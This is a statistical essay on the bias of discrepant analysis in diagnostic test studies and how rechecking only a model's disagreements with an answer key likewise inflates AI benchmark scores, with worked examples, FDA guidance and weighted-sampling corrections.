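In 2000, Hadgu objected to more than the size of the bias. Subtil and colleagues report that critics consider the method unscientific because the new test helps determine the patients' true status, which leads to incorporation bias. This bias arises when the test being evaluated is part of its own reference standard.

Rechecking only the disagreements makes the number of specimens classed as infected depend on which test is being evaluated. With the same specimens, the same reference and the same perfect resolver, a two-sided recheck classes 959 specimens as infected for the original index test and 965 for the coin. The true number is 1,000 in both cases, so the counts should not differ. The difference is small here, but it could be much larger with a resolver that shares the index test's errors.

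The procedure is also one-sided, because the index test's accuracy figures can only stay the same or rise, whatever the resolver finds. An evaluator therefore cannot learn from it that the index test is worse than the uncorrected table indicates, even if the two tests share most of their mistakes. A recheck that included specimens on which the tests agree could show this. Meier suggested in 1998 that a random sample of those specimens should go to the resolver too, and Hawkins and colleagues worked out how to estimate accuracy from such a design.

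The size of the bias in discrepant analysis depends on how many infections both tests missed, and rechecking only the disagreements provides no information about that number. The same counts before and after the recheck are compatible with a few shared misses or with many. A defender could reply that every method based on an imperfect reference is biased, so evaluators should choose the one with the smallest error. That would be reasonable if evaluators could tell which error is smallest, but they can't tell from these counts. This lack of information is a stronger objection than the 4.4 points in the worked example, because it applies even when the bias is small.

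### Discrepant analysis after the dispute

Evaluators continued to recheck only the disagreements. *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department* (2010) compared a laboratory's own PCR test with a test that stains the bacteria with fluorescent antibodies. The researchers retested the samples on which the two disagreed, using a third test with fluorescent probes that attach to the bacterium's genetic material. The PCR test's sensitivity rose from 93.6% to 94.5%, its specificity from 88.6% to 93.6%, and its positive predictive value from 71.0% to 84.3%.

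Most of the change was in specificity, for which Green and colleagues found rechecking only the disagreements fairly reliable. The paper puts the staining method's specificity at 99% to 100% and its sensitivity at 61% to 92%, so the uncorrected specificity of the PCR test was probably too low. The researchers also reran their own PCR test on all the discrepant samples and got the same results every time, which rules out random errors but not a consistent reaction to the wrong piece of DNA. They added that the specificity "might have improved further" if they could have taken follow-up samples, but when only disagreements are rechecked, follow-up could not have lowered it.

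*Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test* (2022), a study in Chinese hospitals, compared two commercial tests that detect the DNA of chlamydia and gonorrhoea, using one as the index test and the other as the reference. The two tests disagreed about chlamydia in 11 urine samples. DNA sequencing agreed with the index test on three of these and with the reference on eight. After this recheck, the study reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 98.3% for the index test.

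Sequencing contradicted the index test more often than it supported it, yet the reported sensitivity was 100%. The eight samples must all have been positive on the index test, because a single confirmed miss would have lowered that figure. The 100% therefore means only that the study found no infection that the index test missed but the reference detected and sequencing confirmed. It doesn't measure how many infections both commercial tests missed, and two similar tests might well miss the same ones.

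The problem also affects literature reviews. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)* (2019), a systematic review of chlamydia and gonorrhoea tests on vaginal samples, warns that published estimates may be too high because studies used discrepant analysis. Averaging such studies makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove a bias they share.

Researchers can retest disagreements without using the results to improve the score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023), a study of a test for infections in joint fluid, examined discordant specimens with additional PCR tests and, in some cases, further tests on bacteria grown from the specimen. It reported these findings but calculated the panel's accuracy from the original results.

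## Do repairs of AI benchmarks have the same bias?

Benchmark repairs have the same bias if reviewers recheck only the items on which a model was marked wrong, which is a common practice. The items on which the model and the answer key agree stay unchanged, like the specimens on which two chlamydia tests agreed, and some of those shared answers are wrong. For accuracy, a short calculation using published figures on real models gives an estimate of the bias.

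### What a repair does to a model's score

Suppose a perfect reviewer looks at every item on which the model's answer differs from the key's, and corrects the key wherever it is wrong. There are then four kinds of item:

| Model and key | Model's answer | Rechecked? | Counts after the repair as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Right | No | Right |
| Agree | Wrong | No | Right |
| Disagree | Right | Yes | Right |
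| Disagree | Wrong | Yes | Wrong |

Only the items in the second row get the wrong mark, so

**repaired accuracy − true accuracy = share of items on which model and key give the same wrong answer**

This excess can't be larger than the key's error rate, and is usually much smaller if the key's errors are unrelated to the model's. In the earlier example of 1,000 four-option questions, the model is right on 80%, the key is right on 95%, and their errors are independent, so they give the same wrong answer on about three questions. The repair raises the score from 76.3% to 80.3%, which is 0.3 points too high.

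Now suppose the model is still right on 80% of the questions but has learned all 50 of the key's mistakes, so it scores 85%. The reviewer checks the 150 questions where the model disagrees with the key and finds that the key is right every time. The score stays at 85%, five points too high, and the reviewer may well conclude that the key has no errors.

Some bad questions have no right answer, so maintainers delete them instead of correcting the key. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions are like this. The model is right on 90% of the other 950 and happens to match the key on 20 of the 50. The reviewer deletes the 30 where the model disagreed with the key, and the other 20 still count as correct. The score is 875/970, or 90.2%. This is only slightly above the model's 90% on the valid questions, because a model this good would have answered about 18 of 20 valid questions correctly anyway.

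### When reviewers recheck only one model's disagreements

A repair can also distort the comparison between two models. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 50 of them with wrong answer keys, and models A and B each answer 900 items correctly. A repeats the wrong key on 20 items. Reviewers recheck only the items where A's answer differs from the key, so they correct the other 30 wrong keys but miss these 20. On those 20 items, B is right on 15, repeats the wrong key on three and gives another wrong answer on two. After the repair, A scores 920 and B scores 888, although they are equally accurate.

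| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 900 | 900 |
| Right answers marked wrong | 0 | 15 |
| Wrong answers marked right | 20 | 3 |
| Score after the repair | 920 | 888 |

Two equally accurate models now differ by 3.2 percentage points. Part of this gap may have existed before the repair, if A repeated more of the key's mistakes than B did. But the repair can create a gap by itself. Suppose each model repeats 20 wrong keys, with no overlap, and is right on 25 of the other wrong-key items. Both score 895 at first. Rechecking the items where A disagrees with the key raises A's score to 920. It also corrects all 20 keys that B had repeated, so B loses 20 points. If B is right on 17 of the 20 items whose keys are still wrong, it gains only 8 points from the other corrections, and its score falls to 883.

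*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The study used 20,000 images for which an earlier panel had listed all the classes it considered acceptable. An image classifier called ViT-3B made 676 apparent mistakes on them. Five reviewers checked all 676 and decided that in 298 cases the model was right, the image was unclear or the label was faulty. This raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%.

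A second classifier, Greedy Soups, scored 98.1% on the revised labels, but 198 of its apparent mistakes were answers that no reviewer had yet considered. The reviewers found that 82 of these were correct and another 10 involved problematic images, which raised the model's accuracy to 98.6%. Its lead over ViT-3B grew from 0.2 to 0.7 points because reviewers had now checked its disagreements with the labels, as they had already done for ViT-3B.

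Vasudevan and colleagues also compared the models with the best human labeller from the earlier study, on 1,000 images. ViT-3B scored 97.8% and the human 97.4%, a difference of four images. The earlier panel had checked the human's answers once. The new reviewers rescored those answers with the revised labels but re-examined only the models' mistakes. Re-examining the human's mistakes as well could easily have closed the gap.

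*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges a possible circularity of this kind. Its dataset labels short sentences by what they reveal about the speaker, such as being an adult or a vegetarian. Gao and colleagues could not relabel the whole collection, so they used the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose a sample, with about twice as many sentences where Claude disagreed with the original labels as where it agreed. They then tested Claude and three other models on the relabelled sample, and Claude came first on five of the nine labels.

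This is a milder case than discrepant analysis, because annotators also relabelled the agreements in the sample, at first without seeing the model's answers. The choice of sentences could even have lowered Claude's scores, since its disagreements include its own mistakes. But a senior expert later reviewed some cases where a model and an annotator still disagreed, and such a review can only move labels towards the model's answers. Gao and colleagues advise readers to consider the possible bias when reading Claude's scores.

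They also scored models on a larger set, in which the sentences outside the sample kept their original labels. For the label "child", the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct, rose from at most 44% on the sample to above 70% on the larger set. Much of this rise probably comes from adding sentences on which Claude and the original labels agreed and which nobody had rechecked.

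### Pooling the disagreements of many models

If reviewers in the first example recheck every item where A or B disagrees with the key, only three wrong keys remain, the ones that both models repeat. Both models then score 903, so the false gap disappears. Adding more models should leave fewer errors, because a wrong key goes unchecked only if every model repeats it.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* to make "platinum" versions of fifteen benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading language models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. In a sample of 300 arithmetic problems from the SVAMP benchmark, they deleted 27 bad questions and corrected three answers. They point out that their error counts are lower bounds, because all the models might read an ambiguous question the same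 way its author did.

The method suits its purpose of finding out whether models still fail on simple tasks. A person has checked every reported failure, so if the reviewers were right, none is due to a bad question. The method is less suited to scoring later models. A new model that is better than all those in the pool may be the first to answer a question correctly where the others repeated the answer key's mistake, and it will lose a point for being right.

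Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) applied the same rule in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, when they relabelled ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 images on which researchers usually test classifiers. They considered it safe to keep an original label without review if all the models they consulted agreed with it, so human raters reviewed only the remaining 24,889 images. The rule is safe only if classifiers rarely repeat ImageNet's wrong labels.

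### How often do models repeat wrong labels?

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) looked for label errors in ten datasets. For ImageNet, an algorithm used the predictions of a classifier, ResNet-50, to flag 5,440 images whose labels looked doubtful. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged image. For 1,428 images, a majority preferred the class the algorithm had suggested.

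On these 1,428 images, ResNet-18, a small classifier, gave the original, wrong label 6.5% of the time. NASNet-large, which scored much higher overall, gave it 19.6% of the time. Without the corrections, about 280 of NASNet-large's wrong answers and about 93 of ResNet-18's would have counted as correct, or 0.6% and 0.2% of the whole validation set.

Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models pick up the systematic errors in the labels. The way they chose the images may also have contributed, because every new label was one that ResNet-50 had favoured, which gives an advantage to models that resemble it. Among 34 classifiers, ResNet-18 came first on the corrected labels and a version of ResNet-50 came second. But another version of ResNet-50 came only 28th, so resemblance can't explain the whole ranking.

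Flagged images don't reliably show how often models repeat wrong labels, because the algorithm picks images whose labels a classifier gives a low probability. Finding the other wrong labels requires relabelling every image. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) did this for ImageNet's validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, using seven trained annotators, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong.

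*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used the new labels to study 103 classifiers. One of them, a ResNet-50, disagreed with the original label on about a quarter of the images, and the label was wrong for 28% of these, or 7% of all images. By Guo's count, 11.1% of all labels are wrong, so the classifier must have given the same wrong answer as the original label on roughly 4% of the images. With 1,000 classes, unrelated errors would almost never match. A perfect recheck of the classifier's disagreements would therefore leave more than a third of the wrong labels in place and overstate its accuracy by about 4 points.

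The overlap is large partly because these classifiers learned from labels produced in the same way as the test labels. Beyer and colleagues found signs of this in photographs that show several objects. Most pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor and a keyboard, but ImageNet stores only one label per picture. A model that chose at random among the correct labels would match the stored label on 29.9% of the desktop computer images. Two leading classifiers matched it on 71.1%, so they had apparently learned which object the original labels tended to name.

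Volkov and colleagues report that the new labels also raise accuracy by up to 1.2% for classifiers trained on ImageNet and by 5–6% for language models that can process images. This difference would make sense if the classifiers had gained many undeserved points from the wrong labels, while the language models had mostly lost points. But the annotators could see suggestions from AI models, which in a second round were such language models. The suggestions may have biased some labels towards those models' answers.

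Language models can also learn a key by seeing it during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such a case in a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, where automatic tests decide whether a model's change to the code is correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a specific parameter name that the task never clearly asked for. The model's written reasoning included details of the software's later release that pointed to the right name. An audit of only the tasks GPT-5.2 failed would have skipped all 31.

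### Where reviewers find errors, and how common errors are

Model failures are still the best place to look for label errors. Guo found 1,892 ImageNet images on which 66 classifiers all disagreed with the stored label. Among those with a clear new annotation, the stored label was wrong for 61%, compared with 11.1% of all images. A reviewer will therefore find many more errors per hour among these images than in a random sample. When the chosen models all fail on fewer images, a larger share of those images tends to be mislabeled.

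The images whose labels none of the 66 classifiers predicted can't be used as a sample to estimate ImageNet's error rate. Treating them as typical would suggest that 61% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. Counting only the roughly 1,100 errors among them would give a rate of 2.2%, which is too low because they contain only about a fifth of all the wrong labels. For each of the other wrong labels, at least one classifier predicted the same wrong label.

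To check what their algorithm had missed, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images that it had not flagged, one from each class. The experts found label problems in 16% of them. Flagged images were 2.6 times as likely to have problems, but 89% of ImageNet's images were unflagged, so most of the problems were among those. This check raised the estimated error rate for ImageNet from 6% to about 20%. In more than half of the unflagged images with problems, the labelled object appeared alongside another one, so the share of labels that were simply wrong was lower.

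OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. It found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the benchmark. The flaws were mainly tests that rejected correct solutions or demanded features that the task hadn't mentioned. Tests for the other 362 tasks, which o3 solved consistently, could have the opposite flaw of accepting incomplete solutions, and a review of failures is unlikely to find it. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark and did not calculate repaired scores.

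A later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of 731 tasks, did find tests that let incomplete solutions pass. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter read the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Software engineers reviewed these and judged 249 broken. For about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, lenient tests were the problem they named most often. The engineers did not review the other 445 tasks, so OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the benchmark is broken could be too low.

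*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by choosing questions at random, regardless of how models had answered them. Fourteen experts examined 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. After weighting the subjects by size, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. But when Vendrow and colleagues compared their own revisions with the experts' annotations on 100 shared questions, they found one where an expert had changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

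A random sample also shows how models do on the faulty questions. Models usually scored worse on these than on sound questions, but in formal logic and professional law they scored about as well or better. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the stored answers. Some faulty questions are merely unclear, so a model could also have answered them correctly by guessing what the author meant.

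### How much do corrected labels change the scores?

Correcting a benchmark's errors sometimes has little effect on how models rank. Northcutt and colleagues found that the ranking of ImageNet classifiers stayed essentially the same after they removed or corrected the errors they had identified. Gema and colleagues report larger changes in the subjects with the most errors. In virology, where 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, one model moved from 16th place to a tie for first when only the sound questions were counted. But the ten models they compared differed by at most three of the 43 remaining questions, so chance could explain much of the change in ranking.

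ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one classifier, CLIP, could not identify in any of 324 zoomed views. About half of its images come from ImageNet, and Guo found that 32% of those have no correct label in the answer key. But when Guo counted only the classes that annotators had found in each image as correct, and left out images that showed none of the 1,000 classes, the best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3% (95% confidence interval for the change, −0.2 to 2.2 points). Models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

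The change is small because two large effects nearly cancel. The corrected labels counted 26% of the model's apparent mistakes as right, which raised its score by about 9 points. They also counted 13% of its apparent successes as wrong, because the class it had named was not in the image, and this lowered its score by about 8 points. Reviewers who rechecked only the images where the model disagreed with the original labels would have found only the first group and reported an accuracy of nearly 74%, much further from the corrected figure than the original score was.

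## How can labels be rechecked without that bias?

An evaluator can remove the bias by also sending a random sample of the agreements to the resolver. If the resolver checks 10% of them, each error it finds there represents about ten errors among all the agreements. The evaluator therefore weights each checked specimen by the inverse of its group's sampling rate. The weight is 1 for the disagreements, which are all checked, and about 10 for the agreements.

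### Sampling the agreements

In the example of 10,000 specimens, a 10% sample means 61 of the specimens on which both tests were positive and 843 of those on which both were negative. About one of the 61 and five of the 843 should be errors. With a perfect resolver, the expected results are:

| Index test | Reference | Specimens | Retested | Found infected | Weight | Estimated infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
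| Positive | Positive | 609 | 61 | 60 | 10 | 599 |
| Positive | Negative | 641 | 641 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Negative | Positive | 321 | 321 | 150 | 1 | 150 |
| Negative | Negative | 8,429 | 843 | 5 | 10 | 50 |

The index test is positive on 799 of the estimated 999 infected specimens and negative on 8,550 of the other 9,001. This gives a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, which match the true values.

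The weights are essential because disagreements make up half of the retests but only a tenth of all specimens, and the index test is wrong on most of the disagreements. Without the weights, the 1,866 retested specimens would give a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 70%.

This design doesn't require the tests' errors to be independent. If both tests missed the same 150 infections instead of 50, the sample would contain about 15 of them, and the estimated sensitivity would still be 80%. Rechecking only the disagreements would give 94% in that case.

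### An estimate that rests on five errors

Chance has a large effect on such a small number of errors. If the resolver finds five infections among 843 specimens, the 95% confidence interval for the whole group of 8,429 is about 16 to 116 infections. The index test's sensitivity could then be between 75% and 83%. Its specificity hardly changes, because 100 specimens are a small fraction of 9,000.

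In a study of 1,000 specimens, a 10% sample would contain 84 double negatives, with an average of 0.5 errors among them. The resolver would find no errors about 60% of the time, and in those cases the estimated sensitivity would be about as high as in discrepant analysis. The FDA warned in its draft *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2003) that the required sample may be so large that testing every specimen is simpler.

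Hawkins and colleagues worked out the standard errors for this design in 1999, and published a further paper on it in 2001. Suppose a group makes up a share p of all n specimens, and the resolver finds that a share r of the m specimens it retests are infected. The group then contributes p × r to the estimated prevalence, with

**variance of p × r ≈ p² × r × (1 − r) / m + r² × p × (1 − p) / n**

The first term comes from retesting only part of the group, and the second from the limited size of the study. For the double negatives, the first term is about 10,000 times larger than the second, so collecting more specimens without retesting more of them would barely help. The full formula also accounts for the constraint that the four groups' shares add up to one.

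In the example, the standard error of the sensitivity is 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if the resolver tested all 10,000 specimens. Doubling the sample of double negatives would reduce the standard error to 1.7 points, while retesting more double positives would leave it almost unchanged.

The design still saves work. To get a standard error of 2.1 points by running the index test and the resolver on a simple random sample, an evaluator would need about 3,560 resolver tests instead of 1,866. Hawkins and colleagues report a similar saving in an invented example with 3,000 specimens, where the resolver tests 200 from each of the four groups. The estimated sensitivity is 95.6%, compared with 90% against the imperfect reference. They calculate that the 800 resolver tests are as informative as about 1,450 tests on randomly chosen specimens. (Their formulas actually give a standard error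 of about 0.6 points for these counts, not the 0.7 they report, so the saving is larger.)

This assumes a perfect resolver. Even small errors matter because the weights multiply them. A resolver with a specificity of 99.5% would wrongly report about four infections among the 843 double negatives, which would nearly double the number found and lower the estimated sensitivity to about 77%.

### Studies that verify only some patients

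Colin Begg and Robert Greenes used the same kind of reasoning in 1983 for studies in which only some patients receive the reference standard. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues give several reasons for this in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. For example, when doctors use a scan to check whether a cancer has spread, they can biopsy a suspicious spot, but if the scan shows nothing, they don't know where to biopsy.

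Suppose doctors have a perfect reference test and use it on all 1,250 patients with a positive index test but only 875 of the 8,750 with a negative one. They find 800 infections in the first group and 20 in the second. If they analyze only these patients, the index test appears to have a sensitivity of 98% (800/820) and a specificity of 66% (855/1,305). This error is called partial verification bias.

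The Begg-Greenes correction assumes that unverified patients are as likely to be infected as verified patients with the same index test result. If 20 of 875 verified negatives are infected, then about 200 of all 8,750 negatives should be. Another 800 infected patients tested positive, so the sensitivity is 800/1,000, or 80%, and the specificity is 95%. The same method works for two tests if a sample of the specimens on which they agree is also rechecked. There are then four groups of specimens instead of two, one for each combination of results.

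The correction is valid only if the decision to verify a patient depends solely on the observed test result. Suppose some patients with negative results looked ill, so doctors verified 40 of the 200 infected patients in that group instead of 20, while still verifying 875 patients in all. The correction would then estimate 400 missed infections and a sensitivity of 67%. De Groot and colleagues point out that researchers can't detect this problem from the data, because the data don't include what influenced the doctors. If the study recorded the patients' symptoms, multiple imputation can use them to fill in each missing reference result several times with plausible values, and then combine the analyses.

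Their example of an elbow test shows how hard the assumption can be to judge. The study planned X-rays for patients who couldn't fully extend the elbow, and a telephone call after 7 to 10 days for those who could. However, 181 patients in the second group had X-rays anyway. De Groot and colleagues used these patients to estimate how many fractures X-rays would have found in the whole group. The share of patients with a negative test who had no fracture then fell below the desired 97%. But if doctors had X-rayed the patients who worried them most, this estimate would be too pessimistic.

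An evaluator who draws the agreements at random doesn't have this difficulty, because chance alone decides which of them the resolver checks.

### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's final *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises manufacturers not to calculate accuracy from a table revised by discrepant analysis. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements, even when a reference standard is used to resolve them. An unbiased estimate also requires retesting at least some of the agreements, and the guidance cites the 2001 paper by Hawkins and colleagues, among others, on how to do this. The guidance is not legally binding.

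If the comparison method isn't an accepted reference standard, the FDA asks manufacturers to report positive and negative percent agreement instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity". Positive percent agreement is the share of the comparison method's positives that the new test also calls positive, and negative percent agreement is the corresponding share of its negatives. Both are calculated the same way as measured sensitivity and specificity, so the new names don't remove any bias, but they make it clear that the figures measure agreement rather than correctness.

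The guidance includes an invented study of 220 people. Both tests are positive in 40, only the new test in five, only the comparison method in four, and neither in 171. The true status of everyone is also given, which allows this comparison:

| | Among positives | Among negatives |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity and specificity | 86.3% | 99.4% |
| Percent agreement with the comparison method | 90.9% | 97.2% |
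| After a perfect recheck of the nine disagreements | 97.8% | 100% |

The recheck shows that the new test was right in eight of the nine disagreements. The FDA allows manufacturers to report this result separately. But the new test missed seven people with the condition, and the recheck could reveal only one of these misses because the comparison method also missed the other six.

Like measured sensitivity and specificity, percent agreement changes with prevalence. In one FDA example, quadrupling the number of people without the condition while keeping both tests' error rates the same lowers positive agreement from 90.9% to 76.8%. The FDA discourages reporting overall agreement by itself. In another of its examples, two new tests each agree with the comparison method on 552 of 572 people, but one has a positive agreement of 68% and the other 98%.

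The FDA's 2003 draft guidance reserved the term "sensitivity" for comparisons with a "perfect standard", meaning one with a negligible risk of error. The final version allows the term for comparisons with the "best available method", as judged by doctors, laboratories and regulators. A manufacturer may report sensitivity against a method that sometimes errs, but the FDA asks manufacturers to consult it first if the errors are more than negligible.

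*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study the manufacturer submitted to the FDA, follows this pattern. It reports sensitivity and specificity against culture for organisms, but percent agreement for antibiotic resistance genes. Additional tests confirmed 76 of the panel's 79 apparent false positives, but the published figures still count those 76 as false positives.

### Practice in 2026

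*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (Tai, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared a new test for 22 respiratory viruses and bacteria with an established one. The main analysis covered 1,482 nasal swabs from three US sites. Across these and a set of archived swabs, the two tests disagreed on 86 individual results. Another laboratory rechecked those results with a third test, which matched the new test in 55 cases and the established test in 31.

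Tai and colleagues reported these results but did not reclassify any samples, because the third test can also make mistakes and the laboratory had used it only on disagreements. For rhinovirus and enterovirus, which the panel reports as one result, the new test detected 172 of the 188 infections that the established test had found, a positive agreement of 91.5%. The third test contradicted the established test on 13 of the 16 apparent misses and confirmed two extra detections by the new test. Reclassifying these samples would have raised the positive agreement to 98.3% (174/177).

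This follows the FDA's advice against revised figures, but it doesn't estimate accuracy. Nobody retested the cases where the two tests agreed, so the study can't show how many infections both missed.

British guidance is less explicit. Where no gold standard exists, the UK Health Security Agency's current document, *Evaluations, validations and verifications of diagnostic tests* (2025), suggests a "consensus result approach" without explaining how to reach the consensus. If the new test's result counts towards the consensus, the test helps define the standard it is measured against.

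A draft replacement, the UKHSA's *Validation and verification of diagnostic tests* (2026), is more careful, advising laboratories not to let the new test's results define who has the disease. It also suggests reporting accuracy twice, once against the original reference alone and once against a composite of several sources of evidence.

However, the draft also describes a third test on discordant results as potentially useful, such as using PCR to confirm DNA found by a sequencing test. Both methods would detect contaminating DNA in the specimen, so they may share false positives. The draft's advice on imperfect references doesn't mention retesting a sample of the results on which the tests agreed, so a laboratory could follow the advice on discordant results and still produce a biased table.

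### What a benchmark report would have to disclose

An AI benchmark report that met the FDA's standard would first give the model's score against the original answer key and call it agreement with the key. For a benchmark with two classes, such as abusive and harmless comments, it would give positive and negative agreement separately, since overall accuracy can hide a large difference between them. If reviewers then rechecked some items, readers would need to know the following:

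| Disclosure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Which models' disagreements the reviewers checked | These models gain the most from a one-sided repair |
| How many agreements they checked, and whether they chose them at random | Without a random sample, nobody can estimate the shared errors |
| How many errors they found in each group | Readers can recalculate the score with the right weights |
| Who the reviewers were, and whether they could see the model's answer | Reviewers who see a plausible answer may be inclined to accept it |
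| Whether all items received the same kind of review | An expert and a crowd worker may apply different definitions |

A report could publish a corrected key without all this, but it couldn't present the model's score on that key as its accuracy. For that, it would need the weighted estimate:

**accuracy = share of agreements × share of sampled agreements that are right + share of disagreements × share of disagreements on which the model is right**

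The earlier model is right on 80% of 1,000 questions but has learned all 50 of the key's mistakes, so it agrees with the key on 850. Rechecking the other 150 reveals no errors in the key. A random 10% sample of the agreements contains 85 questions, and the key should be wrong on about five of them. The estimated accuracy is then 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 83%. The interval is wide, but it excludes the 85% that the model would have scored without the sample, and the sample adds only 85 reviews.

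If the model's errors are unrelated to the key's, the same check will usually find no errors. The model with a repaired score of 80.3% agreed with the original key on 763 questions, and about three of those shared answers were wrong. If reviewers check a random 76 of the 763 and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that at most about 30 of the shared answers are wrong. The report could then state that the repaired score is at most three points too high.

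The weights depend on how reviewers chose the items, not on which model is being scored. Researchers can therefore use the same rechecked items and weights to estimate a later model's accuracy without bias, provided that its developers haven't trained it on the new labels. The estimate will usually be less precise, because more of the later model's mistakes fall on items with a weight of ten.

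## Do several imperfect references add up to a good one?

Several imperfect tests can make a better reference than one, but only if their errors seldom coincide and the rule for combining them suits the quantity researchers want to estimate. A composite reference standard uses a rule that researchers choose in advance, such as counting a patient as infected if either of two tests is positive. The rule does not use the index test's result. *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) proposed this standard as an alternative to discrepant analysis.

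### The proposal

Alonzo and Pepe illustrated the idea with chlamydia results from 324 men and women. The index test was an enzyme immunoassay, which uses antibodies to detect molecules from the bacterium, and the two references were culture and PCR. Under their rule, a specimen counts as infected if either culture or PCR is positive. The laboratory therefore has to run PCR on all 301 culture-negative specimens, whereas under discrepant analysis it would run PCR only on the 10 for which culture and the immunoassay disagreed.

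| Reference | Counted as infected | Sensitivity of the immunoassay | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture alone | 23 | 87.0% (20/23) | 97.7% |
| Discrepant analysis | 26 | 92.3% (24/26) | 99.0% |
| Culture or PCR positive | 29 | 82.8% (24/29) | 99.0% |

Most of the difference in sensitivity comes from two specimens that were negative on both culture and the immunoassay but positive on PCR. Discrepant analysis doesn't involve running PCR on the 294 specimens that were negative on both tests. If PCR had been positive on nine of them instead of two, the composite would have given a sensitivity of 66.7%, and discrepant analysis would still have given 92.3%. To save money, the laboratory can run PCR on a random sample of the 294 and weight the results, as in the previous section.

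### Either positive or both positive

Suppose the laboratory with the 10,000 specimens adds a second reference test as accurate as the first (sensitivity 75%, specificity 98%), and that all the tests err independently.

Under the "either positive" rule, the composite misses an infection only if both references miss it, and it is correctly negative only if both are negative:

**Se = 1 − (1 − Se₁) × (1 − Se₂)**

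**Sp = Sp₁ × Sp₂**

This gives a sensitivity of 1 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 93.8% and a specificity of 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.0%. Under the "both positive" rule, the roles are reversed:

**Se = Se₁ × Se₂**

**Sp = 1 − (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)**

Here the sensitivity is only 56.3%, but the specificity is 99.96%. The formulas from the second section then give the index test's measured accuracy against each reference:

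| Reference | Its sensitivity | Its specificity | Index test's measured sensitivity (truly 80%) | Index test's measured specificity (truly 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 75% | 98% | 65.5% | 92.9% |
| Either positive | 93.8% | 96.0% | 59.3% | 94.5% |
| Both positive | 56.3% | 99.96% | 79.5% | 91.5% |

The "either positive" composite finds many more infections than a single test, but it makes the estimate of the index test's sensitivity worse because it has 356 false positives instead of 180, and the index test is correctly negative on most of them. The "both positive" composite misses almost half of all infections but has only about four false positives, so almost all of its positives are real infections.

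If the errors were independent, the sensitivity measured under the "both positive" rule and the specificity measured under the "either positive" rule would both be within about half a percentage point of the truth. But if the index test shares its errors with the first reference as far as possible, as in the second section, it is positive whenever that reference is. It is therefore positive on every specimen that meets the "both positive" rule, and its measured sensitivity is 100%.

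### Adding more tests

*Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues, 2015) examines the effect of adding more tests to the "either positive" rule. Unless every test has perfect specificity, the composite gains sensitivity and loses specificity with each addition. With three tests like those above, the index test's measured sensitivity is 53.8%, and with four it is 49.1%. Adding a third test also makes the composite itself less accurate. It misclassifies about 545 specimens with three tests, compared with about 419 with two and 430 with one.

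Schiller and colleagues also found that the bias depends on prevalence, as it does with a single reference. The index test's measured sensitivity against the two-test "either positive" composite would be 77% if half the specimens were infected and 19% if only 1% were.

A later paper from the same group, *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (2018), attributes these problems to a simplistic classification that doesn't account for uncertainty. In the example, the two references disagree on 728 specimens, about 52% of which are infected. The "either positive" rule counts all 728 as infected, and the "both positive" rule counts none. The group prefers latent class analysis, which can instead give each of these specimens a probability of infection.

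MacLean, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian latent class analysis produced diagnostic accuracy estimates that were more interpretable*, show how much the choice of rule can matter with real patients. They estimated the accuracy of composites built from four tests for tuberculosis outside the lungs. For tuberculous meningitis, requiring at least one positive test gave a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 88%. Requiring at least two gave 64% and 99%, and requiring all four lowered the sensitivity to 18%. These figures come from a latent class model, so they depend on its assumptions. The four tests also included Xpert, the DNA-based test that the original study had set out to evaluate, so these composites broke Alonzo and Pepe's rule that the index test must not be part of its own reference.

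### Two positives out of four

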